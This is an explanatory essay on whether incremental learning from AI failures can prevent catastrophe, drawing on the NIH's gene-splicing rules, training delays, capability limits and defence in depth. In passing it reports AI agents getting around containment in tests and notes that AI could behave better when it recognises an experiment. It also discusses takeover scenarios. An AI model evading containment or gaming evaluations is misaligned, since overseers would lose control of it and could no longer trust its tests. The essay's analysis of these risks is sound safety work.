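People who disagree moderately about each claim can disagree widely about the conclusion. Someone who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would put the risk of an irreversible failure at 66%. At 50% each, the risk is about 6%, and at 20% each it is about one in 600. Nobody has measured any of these chances, and Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse to put numbers on them.

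Only the third claim is directly about the incremental method. If it is false, weaker systems will fail in survivable ways that teach developers what they need to know. Otherwise, safety depends on measures people take before they see the failure.

### Catastrophe from smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. The "decisive" route is a sudden event such as an AI takeover. The "accumulative" route consists of many smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption. These harms gradually weaken institutions until society collapses after a shock it could otherwise have survived.

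Suppose a society can recover from a crisis if at least 60% of its essential services still work, but not if fewer do. Fraud, outages and distrust have already disabled 15%, and then a cyberattack disables another 30%. Only 55% still work, so the society cannot recover. If earlier prevention had kept the everyday losses to 5%, the same attack would have left 65% working, and the society could have recovered.

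In that case, incremental work on ordinary harms would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The small harms only need to weaken whatever would have absorbed the final shock, whereas in Heinrich's triangle they have the same cause as the shock. Preventing attacks on hospitals, for example, might greatly improve resilience.

Kasirzadeh uses a scenario and an analysis of complex systems to show how a collapse could happen, but these don't establish how likely it is. Nobody knows where the real threshold for collapse lies, and we couldn't infer it from a falling count of incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about gradual harm, but they blame ordinary commercial and political incentives more than attackers, and they doubt that the result would be existential. The possibility of a catastrophe from accumulated harms also doesn't rule out one caused by a single decisive event.

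### How regulators handled gene splicing

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why the United States had not yet suffered the disasters people feared from several dangerous technologies. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, gene splicing and threats to the atmosphere, and found that regulators had often combined precaution with trial and error. Regulators began with strict protection against the worst plausible outcomes, tested the most important uncertainties, and then adjusted the rules as they learned.

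Gene splicing, which joins DNA from different organisms, is their clearest success. In the early 1970s, biologists planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, before any known injury, a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, issued rules in June 1976:

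- They banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as those with genes for very powerful toxins.
- They sorted other experiments by possible danger and assigned them to four levels of laboratory containment, the strictest of which required airlocks.
- For riskier experiments, they also required weakened bacteria. At one level, no more than one in 100 million could keep the spliced DNA alive outside the laboratory.

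With the weakened bacteria, a careless researcher was much less likely to cause an outbreak. Scientists then deliberately tested a worst case by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

This approach accepts that regulators will make mistakes, but tries to keep the early ones survivable and to err on the side of caution. It also gives researchers a reason to gather evidence, since good results lead to looser rules. It uses Haddon's strategies for containment first, then the incremental method for learning.

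Like the record of injury prevention, this history comes from a society that survived, so the regulators may have been lucky. Gene splicing was also easier to handle than AI in at least two ways. Bacteria cannot recognise an experiment and behave better during it. The NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding, while no agency has comparable influence over AI companies. Containment has already failed in AI tests. AI agents got around it at OpenAI, and a configuration error connected Claude to the internet.

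### Months instead of decades

The NIH took almost two years to write its first rules and several more to relax them. Car safety took far longer. Seat belt use was 86% in 2012, 44 years after the first federal standards. Safeguards that came late were still useful because the hazard had hardly changed.

Reviewers have much less time with AI. METR's reviews of the risks from Anthropic's mid-July models came out three to four months after the date they covered. If a developer produced a much more capable model every four months, outside reviewers would barely finish reviewing one before the next arrived.

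Automated AI research could shorten the time further. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI progress. They thought competition pressured every company and country not to slow down alone.

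### Training delays

Some developers have started to act without waiting for losses. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Landymore, the main aim was to gain time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no specific security incident had prompted the decision.

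In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

The delay could have benefits that the estimate does not measure. Anthropic's staff get at least six weeks to improve security and alignment before the model exists. It is unknown whether they will fix a serious weakness in that time, but doing so would make the delay useful even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

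Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The table shows Lifland's estimates alongside those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). "Superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people.

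| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project's models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that they are uncertain. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. Each day of waiting gains 2.6 days in the 14-day case but only 2.1 in the 60-day case. At the 60-day rate, gaining one year would take a wait of about 174 days, and probably longer, since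 the gain per day is smaller for the longer wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the right response is to stop rather than slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines someone driving at 90 kilometres per hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing to 50, but now thinks 85 would be more accurate.

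This disagreement depends on whether clear warnings of an AI disaster would appear early enough for people to respond. With firm braking, a car needs about 45 metres to stop from 90 kilometres per hour, 40 metres from 85 and 14 metres from 50. A driver who sees a cliff edge 20 metres ahead can therefore stop in time at 50, but not at 85 or 90. If the driver can see only a metre ahead, even 50 is too fast. Similarly, slower AI development helps if clear warnings come early enough, but if the first one is the disaster itself, only stopping beforehand would help.

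Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks developers need many years, not one or two, to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Both a pause and the waiting period would certainly achieve less if one company adopted them alone than under an agreement.

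### Agreed limits on capability

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as people's abilities grow.

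A capability limit resembles the NIH's approach more closely than a fixed delay does. A fixed delay ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned anything, whereas a capability limit should stay in place until the evidence is good enough to raise it. But that evidence comes from systems below the limit. Raising the limit in small steps would make the evidence more relevant to the next system, but would not help if an important change in behaviour happened suddenly within one step.

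Companies would also need a shared way to measure capability, and someone would have to check that they kept to the limit. A voluntary agreement may not last if one company can gain a large advantage by breaking it. The proposal *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments act now, while the abilities and risks of very powerful AI are still deeply uncertain, to build the expertise and institutions needed to oversee it. These would help enforce a limit, and much of this work would also be useful if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

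### Prevention, response and recovery

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg set out a scheme for the largest risks in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). It has three layers, which correspond roughly to the three phases of the Haddon matrix. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience helps survivors to recover from a global catastrophe. Extinction requires all three to fail:

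chance of extinction = chance that prevention fails × chance that response then fails × chance that recovery then fails

If each of the three chances is 10%, their product is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves the product, so planners can choose whichever is easiest to reduce. They can also test the defences without waiting for an extinction, by measuring how many suspicious DNA orders a supplier catches, how fast a laboratory identifies a new virus, or how long a city can keep its water running without computers.

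The scheme applies well to an engineered pandemic. Screening DNA orders could prevent one, rapid vaccine production could limit it, and stored food could help the survivors. As with other layered safeguards, the layers could share a weakness. A cyberattack that disabled both laboratories and food distribution, for example, would weaken two layers at once.

An AI takeover is the hardest case because a system that could defeat people's attempts to stop it might also prevent them from recovering. If response and recovery were both certain to fail, the chance of extinction in the example would rise from 0.1% to 10%, and only prevention could reduce it. Backup systems and manual controls would still help against weaker AI systems, including any that caused serious damage but couldn't hold on to power.
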